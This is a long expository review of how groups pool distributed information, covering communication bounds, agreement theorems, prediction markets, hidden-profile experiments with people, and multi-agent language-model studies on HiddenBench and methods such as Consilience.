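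No method that always gives the right answer can do much better in the worst case. Consider the 2ⁿ situations in which cardiology's list contains exactly the patients missing from the pharmacy's. The answer in each is no. Suppose two of these situations, in which the pharmacy has different lists S and T, led to the same exchange of messages. Each department chooses its messages based only on its own list and what it has heard so far, so the same exchange would also take place if the pharmacy had S and cardiology had everyone missing from T, or if the pharmacy had T and cardiology had everyone missing from S. Since S and T differ, at least one of these mixed cases has a patient on both lists, and the departments would wrongly answer no. All 2ⁿ situations therefore need different exchanges, which takes at least n bits. Methods that allow random choices and a small chance of error still need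 on the order of n bits.

For a register of a million patients, the worst case requires about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Computers can send this almost instantly, but two people on the telephone, checking one patient per second, would need more than eleven days without a break. Most cases require less communication. If the pharmacy's list has only 100 names, it can send them as 20-bit numbers, using 2,000 bits in total. If a tenth of all patients are on both lists, checking patients at random will usually find one within a few dozen tries. The hard cases have long lists that share one name or none, as is typically true of a rare and dangerous combination.

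How much the departments must communicate depends on what they want to know, as well as on how much information they hold. If they only wanted to know whether their lists were identical, they could agree on a randomly chosen rule that turns any list into a 64-bit code, and compare codes. Different lists would almost never produce the same code. No similar shortcut exists for finding a name that the lists share.

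A shared index spreads the communication over time but does not reduce the total below the lower bound. Suppose both departments record their information in one register, with one box for the drug and another for the defect. Whoever ticks the second box for a patient sees that the first is already ticked. The departments communicate a little with every entry, over months or years, and discover an overlap as soon as it exists. This works only if both identify patients in the same way, since a misspelt name can hide a match.

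A trusted collector who receives both lists doesn't reduce the number of bits either, but becomes more useful as the number of departments grows. Twenty departments would have to compare lists in 190 pairs, whereas a collector needs only 20 submissions. The departments also don't have to guess who might have relevant information or show one another their patients' records, though the collector still has to think of comparing the lists.

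Exchanging probabilities can take less communication, but it may not give a group the knowledge it needs to act. Frongillo and colleagues describe a method, devised by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which each of two people says only whether their estimate is lower than, higher than or close to what an eavesdropper would expect. The number of messages needed for approximate agreement depends on how closely the two want to agree, not on how much they know. The pharmacy and cardiology could soon settle on a probability of, say, 30 per cent that some patient is on both lists, but they would still not know whether to stop a prescription.

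### When it pays to wait

So far, everyone except Ostrovsky's traders has been trying to help. The scoring rule he studies can also show how a member gains by keeping quiet. Alice and Bob each have a bit that is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the other's, and a company wants to forecast whether the bits match. The public forecast starts at 0.5. Each may revise it once, and the company pays $100 times the reduction in squared error. (A revision that makes the forecast worse costs money.)

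If Alice goes first and has a 1, her honest forecast is 0.6, which reduces the expected error from 0.25 to 0.24 and earns her $1 on average. Bob can then infer her bit, move the forecast to 0 or 1, and collect the rest. If Bob goes first, he reveals his bit by forecasting 0.6 or 0.4. His forecast is off by 0.4 if Alice has a 1 and by 0.6 if she has a 0, so she earns $16 or $36 by correcting it. Both would rather wait. If both wait past the deadline, the company still has its original forecast of 0.5.

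The incentive exists because their bits are complementary. If the company instead asked whether a single coin had landed heads, and both had seen it, whoever spoke first would earn $25 and the other nothing, so both would hurry to speak.

Lying can be even more profitable than waiting. Suppose Alice can revise the forecast both before and after Bob, and he believes she is honest. Her bit is 0, but she forecasts 0.6, as if it were 1, at an expected loss of $3. Bob infers the wrong bit and moves the forecast to the wrong extreme. Alice then corrects it and earns $100. Bob would anticipate this if he thought about her incentives, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium here.

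Ostrovsky cites similar results for a logarithmic version of the scoring rule. When traders' signals are independent, as in this example, honest reporting is generally not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium guarantees that all uncertainty disappears within a finite number of rounds. Honesty can be an equilibrium if the signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, as when several people make unrelated errors in measuring the same thing. Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable security eventually reflects the traders' pooled information, but this may happen too late for a group with a deadline.

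*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) starts from the observation that no combination of experts' beliefs can contain more information than the beliefs themselves. It proposes changing what a prediction market rewards so that experts have reason to publish their private information. Traders then only have to evaluate public evidence, which avoids the matching-bits problem.

### Common priors and perfect reasoning

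Most of these results assume a common prior, which means that people agree on how likely every combination of private information was before anyone received any. The two doctors have one because they both know the whole table of earlier patients. Without a common prior, people may not even reach agreement. Suppose Alice thinks that the two bits match with probability 0.7, whichever bit she has, Bob thinks the probability is 0.3, whichever he has, and each knows the other's view. Stating their probabilities reveals nothing about their bits, so they never converge. They would be willing to bet against each other on whether the bits match, even though pooling their bits would settle the question.

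Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, calls a security "collectively verifiable" if the traders have distributed knowledge of its value. He shows that collective verifiability does not prevent trade between people who openly disagree about what the security is worth. Such trade is ruled out for all priors only if some trader would know, in one world that is still possible, that the value is above some threshold and, in another, that it is below that threshold. Neither Alice nor Bob ever has such knowledge about the match. An oil expert whose tests can show whether a well is worth more or less than a certain amount would meet the condition.

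Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without a common prior or information partitions. They start from probabilities conditional on particular events and impose rules on how these fit together. Collina and colleagues use no prior at all. Their two parties make forecasts every day and learn the true outcome each time. Given what the other party has just said, each must avoid errors that a simple rule applied to its own data could have corrected. A track record thus replaces the common prior, so the model suits a hospital reading thousands of scans better than an organisation facing its first serious accident.

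In these models, people must also draw every conclusion that follows from what they hear. Trader 1 has to work out what each possible price would have meant, and Alice has to work out what Bob would have said if the blood result had been different. Feigenbaum and colleagues leave out the effort this takes and assume that everyone sees the price exactly. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable securities can fail to aggregate information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, and that the market maker's starting price can then affect the result.

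It is hard to tell from a record of a conversation whether people reasoned rationally if one doesn't know what information each of them had. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of alternating probabilities could be the beginning of a rational dialogue, unless someone claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. For example, two people may repeat different probabilities for a hundred rounds and then suddenly converge, and some prior and some private information would make every step rational.

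## Experiments with human groups

Even perfect reasoners can leave information unused if they exchange only prices or probabilities. Psychologists have studied a seemingly easier situation, in which a few people who know different facts meet and talk freely. Their main tool is the hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling their unshared facts.

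### How a hidden profile works

*Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the design with a board of three directors that must decide whether to buy company A or company B. Six arguments favor A and three favor B, all equally strong. Each director knows all three arguments for B but only two for A, and no two directors share an argument for A.

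| | Arguments for A | Arguments for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Director 2 | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Director 3 | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a6 | b1, b2, b3 | A |

All three directors would vote for B, although their combined arguments favour A by two to one. If each director knew four arguments for A, a situation psychologists call a manifest profile, they would all prefer A and choose correctly without telling one another anything.

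The board has distributed knowledge of all nine arguments, and so of the fact that A has more of them. But it does not have distributed knowledge that A is the better purchase, because the arguments, like the hints about Bob's blushing, support that conclusion without proving it. Stasser and Titus (1985), who introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, use "best" to mean only that most of the group's information supports an option. Even fully informed groups do not always choose the best option, so researchers compare groups in which the facts are divided among members with groups in which everyone has all the facts.

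### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus asked 228 psychology students at Miami University, working in groups of four, to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated as positive, neutral or negative. In 18 groups, everyone read the complete profiles. In another 21, each member read only ten attributes for each candidate, eight that all four members saw and two that nobody else in the group saw.

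| Candidate | Positive, full profile | Negative, full profile | Positive, as each member read it | Negative, as each member read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Candidate A's good points and B's bad points were divided among the group's members, so most of them preferred B. In the remaining 18 groups, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus hoped that disagreement would make these groups examine the evidence more closely.

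The experimenters warned all the students that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others in the group might know things they did not. The students stated a preference in private, handed back the descriptions, wrote down what they remembered, and then discussed the candidates until they reached a decision.

| Information | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
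|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided, favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Support for A fell slightly in the last two rows, whereas it would have risen sharply if the students had pooled their facts. In the groups whose facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Of the 47 groups across the whole experiment that began with a single front-runner, 43 chose that candidate. Seven groups chose A despite having divided facts, but each happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

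The students' recall fits this pattern. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most of them had already read these. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

A third of the fully informed students in the experiment did not prefer A before the discussion, so some "wrong" choices may reflect different tastes. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed most of this ambiguity by giving every characteristic a numerical rating and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

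### Results across many studies

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Brodbeck and colleagues put the usual success rate of groups without special help between 0 and 30%. This range covers students and junior and senior practitioners, and tasks in business, hiring, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation.

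Lu and colleagues also related groups' decisions to what they discussed, and *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports the two main correlations. Groups that mentioned a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions (r = 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The proportion of the discussion devoted to unshared facts was more weakly related to decision quality (r = 0.25). Apparently, mentioning these facts at all matters more than how much of the discussion they take up. These are only correlations, however, and a group that already suspects the right answer may look for facts that support it.

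Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They tested human groups on three new tasks before using such tasks on language models. In one task, people choose where to evacuate. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. Two other members know facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. This leaves North Hill, which initially looked like the worst option.

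Across the three tasks, 12.5% of answers were right before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap. In the evacuation task, the answer can almost be deduced from the full set of facts, and each member has only one unshared fact to contribute. Either feature could make pooling easier than in the student election, though the experiment did not test them separately.

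### Shared facts have more chances to come up

The simplest explanation for these failures is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it, even if no one is prejudiced or stubborn. Stasser and Titus pointed out that a fact reaches the discussion if anyone who knows it remembers and mentions it. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

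At these rates, a group in the student election would hear on average 2.4 of A's eight good points and three of A's four bad points. It would hear three of B's four good points but only about one of B's four bad ones. B would still look better, even if everyone spoke honestly and nobody favoured either candidate.

Adding members makes this imbalance worse. In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows has a 94% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows still has a 30% chance. Studies of groups with three to eight members generally support this. Larger groups talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, but they don't necessarily mention more unshared facts or make better decisions. Group size made no significant difference to performance in the heart-rate experiment, where groups had three to six members.

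In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The experimenters gave every member half of the information and divided the other half among them. The groups spent more time discussing the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

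Forgetting adds to the problem. If one member forgets a shared fact, the others can supply it, but an unshared fact is lost when its only holder forgets it. Lightle and colleagues traced the failures in their experiment mainly to errors in recalling unshared facts.

This explanation also implies that a group should do better with a long discussion than with a vote after five minutes. As the discussion goes on, fewer shared facts remain unmentioned, so the next new fact is more likely to be an unshared one. Brodbeck and colleagues cite work by Larson and colleagues in 1996 that supports this.

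### Groups compare preferences instead of facts

Many groups do stop early. Gigone and Hastie gave groups a long series of similar decisions, and on average the groups made 36 of them in 56 minutes. They concluded that members "exchanged and combined their opinions but paid little attention to anything else". With a hidden profile, this leads the group to the wrong choice, because the members' opinions are wrong before anyone speaks.

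Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) tested whether learning other members' preferences hurts performance even without a group discussion. As Nicholson and colleagues describe the experiment, participants worked alone, and some received invented preferences that supposedly came from fellow members. Of those who learned these preferences, 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who did not. Learning the preferences hurt performance even when one of them was for the right option.

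In a hidden profile, the members' preferences all rest largely on the same shared facts. A listener might reasonably treat each colleague's preference as evidence, since it summarises what that colleague knows. Three directors' votes for company B can then seem like three separate reasons to buy it, even though all three directors are relying on b1, b2 and b3.

### Members discount what contradicts their first choice

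Groups might still fail even if every fact came out and nobody pressed for an early vote. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested this in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Each participant read misleading partial information about job candidates, then a written record of an invented discussion in which the members exchanged all the facts and reached no decision. Most participants still failed to pick the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that went against it.

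People see no reason to examine a fact that fits what they already believe, but when a fact doesn't fit, they look for something wrong with it and often find something. They can do this without trying to protect their pride.

But the written record left another explanation open, because the imaginary members in it confirmed one another's shared facts, and people tend to trust a fact more when someone else confirms it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues separated this effect from that of first impressions in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010). They gave some participants facts that favoured candidate C, while the facts that the imaginary members confirmed favoured B and the full record favoured A. After reading the record, 58% of these participants stayed with C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B, so the first impression had more influence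 than the confirmation.

Their second experiment removed the conversation and presented the facts about three applicants for a professorship as three plain lists, one for each member of an imaginary committee.

| What participants did | Share choosing the best applicant |
|---|---|
| Read one list, stated a preference, then read the other two | 25% |
| Read all three lists before choosing | 78% |
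| Read one complete list without repetitions | 87% |
| Read one list each, stated a preference, then discussed in groups of three | 7% of groups |
| Read the complete list, stated a preference, then discussed in groups of three | 100% of groups |

People in the first two rows read the same lists, so the difference of 53 percentage points comes from forming a preference too soon. The samples were small (15 to 18 people in each individual condition and 15 groups in the fourth row), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

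*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to repetition, because people do not correct for hearing the same fact several times. In the table, shared facts appeared on more than one list in the second row and only once in the third, but the results did not differ significantly. Repetition on paper therefore seems to matter less than choosing too early, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect of repetition.

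Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if the members exchanged everything. If each of three members has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer, the chance that none of them does is 0.75³, or 42%, which is close to that estimate. The real groups failed 93% of the time, so the other two explanations would have to account for many of the failures.

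### Remedies

Stasser and Titus had hoped in 1985 that disagreement would be the remedy, but it did not work. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested it again in a better-controlled experiment (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006). Groups of three had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good points and six bad ones. But each group member saw only three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad points for each rival.

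Stasser and Titus had tried to produce disagreement by giving members different facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked for each person's preference before the discussion and used the answers to form groups. They analysed 135 groups.

| Preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
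| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed discussed the case for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, while groups whose members agreed from the start averaged 15 minutes and 54%. In one of the groups that agreed, nobody mentioned any facts about the candidates. The success rate did not depend on whether one member dissented or all three disagreed.

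Comparing the first two rows shows that dissenters can help even when they are wrong, though the difference is only just statistically significant. In the third row, the experimenters had to rely on the few students who happened to prefer C, so whatever led those students to the right answer may explain part of the improvement.

Managers who cannot find someone who really disagrees can ask someone to pretend. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues in which each of three members had to argue for a different candidate. The members mentioned more unshared facts but made no better decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups with free discussion. But the groups with a devil's advocate also reported more personal conflict, which could make a good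 decision harder to carry out. The researchers warn that the method may help less when the hidden profile is stronger.

An easier remedy is to have members exchange what they know about the options before saying which they prefer. When Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told real groups to do this, 40% solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that started with their preferences. A chair could introduce this rule, though it cannot stop members from privately forming a preference while they read the papers for the meeting.

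Members can also benefit from knowing who knows what. When Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum told groups each member's area of expertise in 1995, the groups discussed more unshared facts and solved hidden profiles more often. Brodbeck and colleagues suggest that this happens because members know whom to ask, feel more confident about contributing, and have a reason to believe a fact that nobody else can confirm. Having experts in the group is not enough if the other members don't know what they are experts in. Even acknowledged experts tend to stray from their own field and discuss facts that everyone already knows.

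How a group understands its task also matters. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery and led some groups to believe they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others to believe they did not. Brodbeck and colleagues conclude that groups are more inclined to bargain over opinions when they think they are making a judgement than when they think they are solving a problem.

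Some methods direct a group's attention to evidence against the option it favours. Thürmer and colleagues found in 2015 that groups did better if they made a specific if-then plan to review the advantages of the other options before deciding than if they only resolved to do so. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups choosing a job candidate to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider what they could do about it. This improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. In earlier experiments, neither had improved when researchers changed the size of the group, changed the amount of shared information, or made the group accountable to an outside audience.

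Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, conclude from the successful methods that groups must discuss and think about the information more intensively and with less bias. The failure of assigned advocates suggests that more intensive discussion is not always enough unless members also change how they think about the information.

### Laboratory markets

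Markets can combine information without discussion. The economists Plott and Sunder tested this in 1988 in laboratory markets, using a security whose payoff depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. If it was X, the experimenters told half of the traders that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but it could be deduced from the two clues together, so the group had distributed knowledge of it.

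Plott and Sunder ran three series of markets, and in two of them prices came to reflect the traders' combined information. In one of these, traders could buy a separate security for each state, which paid only if that state occurred. In the other, there was a single security that paid every trader the same amount in any given state. Prices did not come to reflect the combined information in the third series, where there was a single security whose payoff in each state differed from one trader to another.

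With a single security, different payoffs make prices harder to interpret, because a high bidder may know something about the state or may just value the security more. Separate securities reduce this confusion. Traders who know that the state is not Y will not pay for the security that pays only in Y, so its price falls and the others can rule out Y. Like the extra market for one trader's bit, the additional securities let people express a specific piece of what they know.

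*Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compares discussion groups with markets on a hidden-profile task. Groups did better than markets when participants had no conflicts of interest, and worse when they did. Participants trusted groups more than markets to uncover the hidden information, so an organisation that follows its members' instincts may choose a meeting when a market would work better.

### From student groups to organisations

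Researchers can establish causes more firmly in these experiments than in any study of a working organisation, because they decide who knows what and can compare each group with fully informed ones. People can fail to pool even a page or two of facts when there is no rivalry, hierarchy or secrecy. Experienced practitioners often fail too, so the problem is not confined to students.

Hidden-profile experiments cannot show how often organisations make bad decisions by neglecting unshared facts, because the researchers deliberately arrange the facts so that what everyone knows is misleading. When shared and unshared facts support the same choice, concentrating on the shared ones may save time and do little harm to the decision.

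Pooling information is probably harder in the laboratory than at work. Participants often have to hand back their papers and rely on memory, whereas an engineer can bring the test report to the meeting. Most participants are also strangers to one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared groups of strangers with groups that included people who knew one another. When everyone had the same evidence in a criminal case, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect. When members held different clues, groups with familiar members did better. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information.

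Other features of the experiments make the task easier. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that each member had unique information, that one candidate was clearly best and that they had to find that candidate. The members also had no reason to mislead one another. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, point out that people making decisions in groups often have competitive incentives. A department head who wants a larger budget, for example, may withhold a fact that weakens the case for it.

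Above all, the experimenters have already brought together people who between them know every fact they need, and who all know that there is a decision to make. In a large organisation, the people who know the relevant facts may work in different buildings, report to different managers and never learn that anyone is making a decision for which those facts matter.

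## Experiments with groups of language models

Researchers can also run hidden-profile experiments with language models in place of people. Each member of the group, called an agent, is a copy of a model with its own instructions and facts. The experimenter controls all of an agent's input, whereas in experiments with people, researchers control what the members read but not what they remember. The experimenter also keeps every message and can run the same discussion dozens of times, or change one detail and run it again.

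### HiddenBench

The standard test is HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks by Li and colleagues, who devised the evacuation problem with the dam and the tunnel. They wrote some of the tasks themselves, took some from earlier experiments with people on topics such as hiring decisions and criminal investigations, and used a language model to write others on the same hidden-profile pattern. Most tasks have four agents, and seven have three.

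In the evacuation task, all four agents receive the same nine facts, and each also receives one fact of its own. Nobody tells them that their information differs. They first answer alone, then take turns writing a sentence or two for 15 rounds, then answer again. The group's score is the share of its agents that give the right answer.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. On average, groups scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%.

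Both figures come from the same models and the same facts, so comparing them helps to separate two kinds of failure. About a fifth of the time, a model got the answer wrong even when it had every fact, which is a failure of reasoning. Accuracy fell by a further 50 percentage points only when the facts were divided.

That loss could still occur because agents may not state their facts or because others may ignore them. To find out which, Li and colleagues made GPT-4.1 agents disclose all their facts in the first round of discussion on three tasks. Their accuracy after discussion was 96.7%, compared with 23.3% in ordinary discussions and 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. GPT-4.1 could evidently use the facts once they were stated. Adding an agent to summarise each round did not help (accuracy was 10.0%), since a summary cannot include facts that nobody has stated.

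### How a discussion goes wrong

In the version of the evacuation task where North Hill is the right choice, all the agents know that a mudslide blocks the driveway there and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. Only one agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and only one other knows that the truck reported a fire blocking all traffic.

Suppose the first speaker proposes East Town, which is reasonable given the shared facts. According to Li and colleagues, weaker models tend to reply with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town" before any unshared facts have come out. The group then settles on East Town without discussing the two facts that rule it out. Neither fact looks decisive by itself, because one doesn't mention a fire and the other doesn't mention the tunnel, so neither agent has an obvious reason to reopen the question. In the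 paper's first version, *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025), discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on this task from zero to only 3.3%.

Stronger models more often notice that their information differs. Gemini-2.5-Pro agents wrote messages such as "Your point about the dam is new to me" and asked for missing facts.

People seem to be better than language models at bringing up what only they have noticed. In 2025, GPT-4.1 groups scored 20.0% after discussion across the three evacuation tasks, about half the human groups' score. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares people and language models on the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. When only one member had picked a certain card at the start, human groups almost always brought it up early in the discussion, while groups of language models often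 never mentioned it.

### Changing the discussion

Li and colleagues then varied the discussion, again with GPT-4.1 and three tasks.

| Variation | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 15 rounds (standard) | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Agents told that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of four agents told to dissent | 49.2% |
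| Two of four agents told to dissent | 34.2% |
| All four agents told to dissent | 37.5% |

Changing the number of rounds made only a small difference to accuracy relative to the statistical error. Instructing agents to share everything helped more, but accuracy remained far below the 96.7% for forced disclosure. An agent following that instruction has to share ten facts at a sentence or two per turn, and it can't tell which fact the others lack.

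A single dissenter doubled the group's accuracy. The result for four dissenters is misleading, because those agents already scored about 34% before the discussion. The instruction to dissent changed their first answers, and the discussion then barely raised their accuracy.

Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents, 25 points in groups of four and less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, though, and Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each group size above four.

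Larger models improve the accuracy of groups much less than that of a single agent with all the facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, give figures for Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, the accuracy of a single agent with all the HiddenBench facts rises from 35.9% to 86.2%, while the accuracy of groups after an ordinary discussion rises only from 18.5% to 29.2%.

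### Withheld dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured withheld dissent, which would be hard to observe in people without disturbing the discussion. In every round, each agent posted an answer to the group and also answered the same question in a separate query, where it was told that nobody would see the reply. They counted dissent as withheld if an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority's but it posted the majority's answer. They don't claim that the private answer is what a model really believes.

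They use these measurements in a mathematical model of whether a few agents with the right answer can win over a group. The model has three quantities:

- c is the probability that an agent facing a contrary majority withholds its dissent.
- a is the probability that an agent that withholds its dissent also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- γ is the rate at which agents that see dissent change from wrong answers to right ones, minus the rate at which they change from right to wrong.

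A small correct minority grows if correction outweighs conformity:

> (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ/(γ + a)

Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, so the threshold for c, the rate at which agents withhold dissent, is about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, correction (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) outweighs conformity (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20), and the right answer spreads. If they withhold it 70% of the time, correction falls to 0.18 and conformity rises to 0.35, so the right answer dies out.

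Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models in August and September 2026. On HiddenBench and on a hidden-profile task of their own, the further groups were above their threshold, the less they gained from discussion. Telling agents to value cohesion increased withholding, and telling them to answer honestly reduced it. When the experimenters forced agents from four of the models to always state the majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared. Forcing them never to withhold dissent helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave much the same answers in public as in private.

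On the researchers' own task, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld dissent less often than GPT-4o-mini. But they tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the right one. Although GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model, its groups brought out the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion. Groups of a reasoning model also gained more when the researchers switched off its reasoning. The format may have encouraged selective sharing, since agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round.

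### Consilience

Babu and colleagues tried to improve discussions by adding a controller, a program that decides after each message what kind of contribution the group needs next. In their example, three agents choosing between two apartments take turns, repeat the facts they all have and pick the wrong one. The controller instead prompts agents to reveal their private clues.

The method, called Consilience, monitors six things: how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated earlier ones, whether it added evidence, how long the discussion is, and whether the group is agreeing too early. It flags agreement as possibly premature if, in the first few rounds, the agents give one option an average probability above 70% and the last message added little evidence.

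The controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact or contribute relevant evidence. For the first two requests, it picks the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. For the last two, it picks the agent that has spoken least.

One version of the controller follows fixed rules. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one option has strong support, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature agreement. In another version, a language model decides when to call the vote. Every discussion has a maximum length.

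On HiddenBench, the rule-based version averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% for agents that took turns. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 100%, while a single agent with all the facts scored 95.4%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, never scored above about a third with any version.

Part of the gain may come from the agents' instructions. Consilience marks each agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and tells the agent to share useful evidence, while the HiddenBench agents do not know that their information differs. Similar hints helped GPT-4.1 in Li and colleagues' tests, so a fair comparison would give both groups the same instructions.

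Consilience also takes much more computation. Before each step, it tries every request, looks at how the agents' beliefs change, and keeps one result. With four agents and four requests, one step takes four trial messages and sixteen reports of beliefs, and the system discards three quarters of this work. The extra computation provides a statistical guarantee that the controller's proposal will usually be close to the best available by the system's own score, but the guarantee applies to each step and not to the group's final answer. The rule-based controller averaged 82% on the same 12 models without the trials, so they made little difference to accuracy.

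Stopping a discussion early saves computation but can reduce accuracy. In 400 trials with Qwen3-8B, where the system chose at random among acceptable requests, discussions under a language-model controller lasted 9.5 rounds on average and reached the right answer 83% of the time. When the controller could also call a vote, they averaged 5.4 rounds and reached the right answer 63% of the time. In the main comparison across 12 models, however, both versions averaged 80% accuracy.

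### Newer results

The early finding that groups do far worse than one fully informed agent no longer holds in general. Babu and colleagues also tested 12 models on travel-planning tasks where the best plan depends on adding up several people's preferences. Groups whose agents simply took turns scored 50%, while single agents with all the information scored 37%.

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the clearest improvement on HiddenBench itself. In November 2026 they gave the tasks to groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents and varied what the agents exchanged. A group that talks might do better than one agent merely because it produces more text and so has more attempts. To account for this, they also calculated how often at least one of several agents working separately would be right with the same total compute.

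| What the agents exchange | Group accuracy | At least one separate agent right |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a common board | 36.9% | 70.0% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are divided | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| Only their own private facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |

Forwarding facts did about as well as giving one agent all the facts and the same budget (94.2%). Even the two-round debate scored more than twice the average that Li and colleagues found for 15 earlier models. He and colleagues changed both the model and the form of the discussion, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

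Debate did worse than forwarding because agents passed on conclusions they had drawn from partial facts, and others adopted them. In a related test, where agents could attach comments to the facts they shared, one discussion included an argument that misled even an agent that had every fact, so stating the facts is not always enough. On this evidence, a group should exchange its facts before its opinions, as the experiments with people also suggest. But the agents could share their facts easily because each private fact came as a separate item they could copy, whereas employees seldom have a list of the things they know and their colleagues don't.

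He and colleagues also let agents organise themselves. Each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of discussions, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. But these groups used as much text as about 21 agents working alone, and about two thirds of it was for coordination. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.8-27B agents regularly organised themselves this way.

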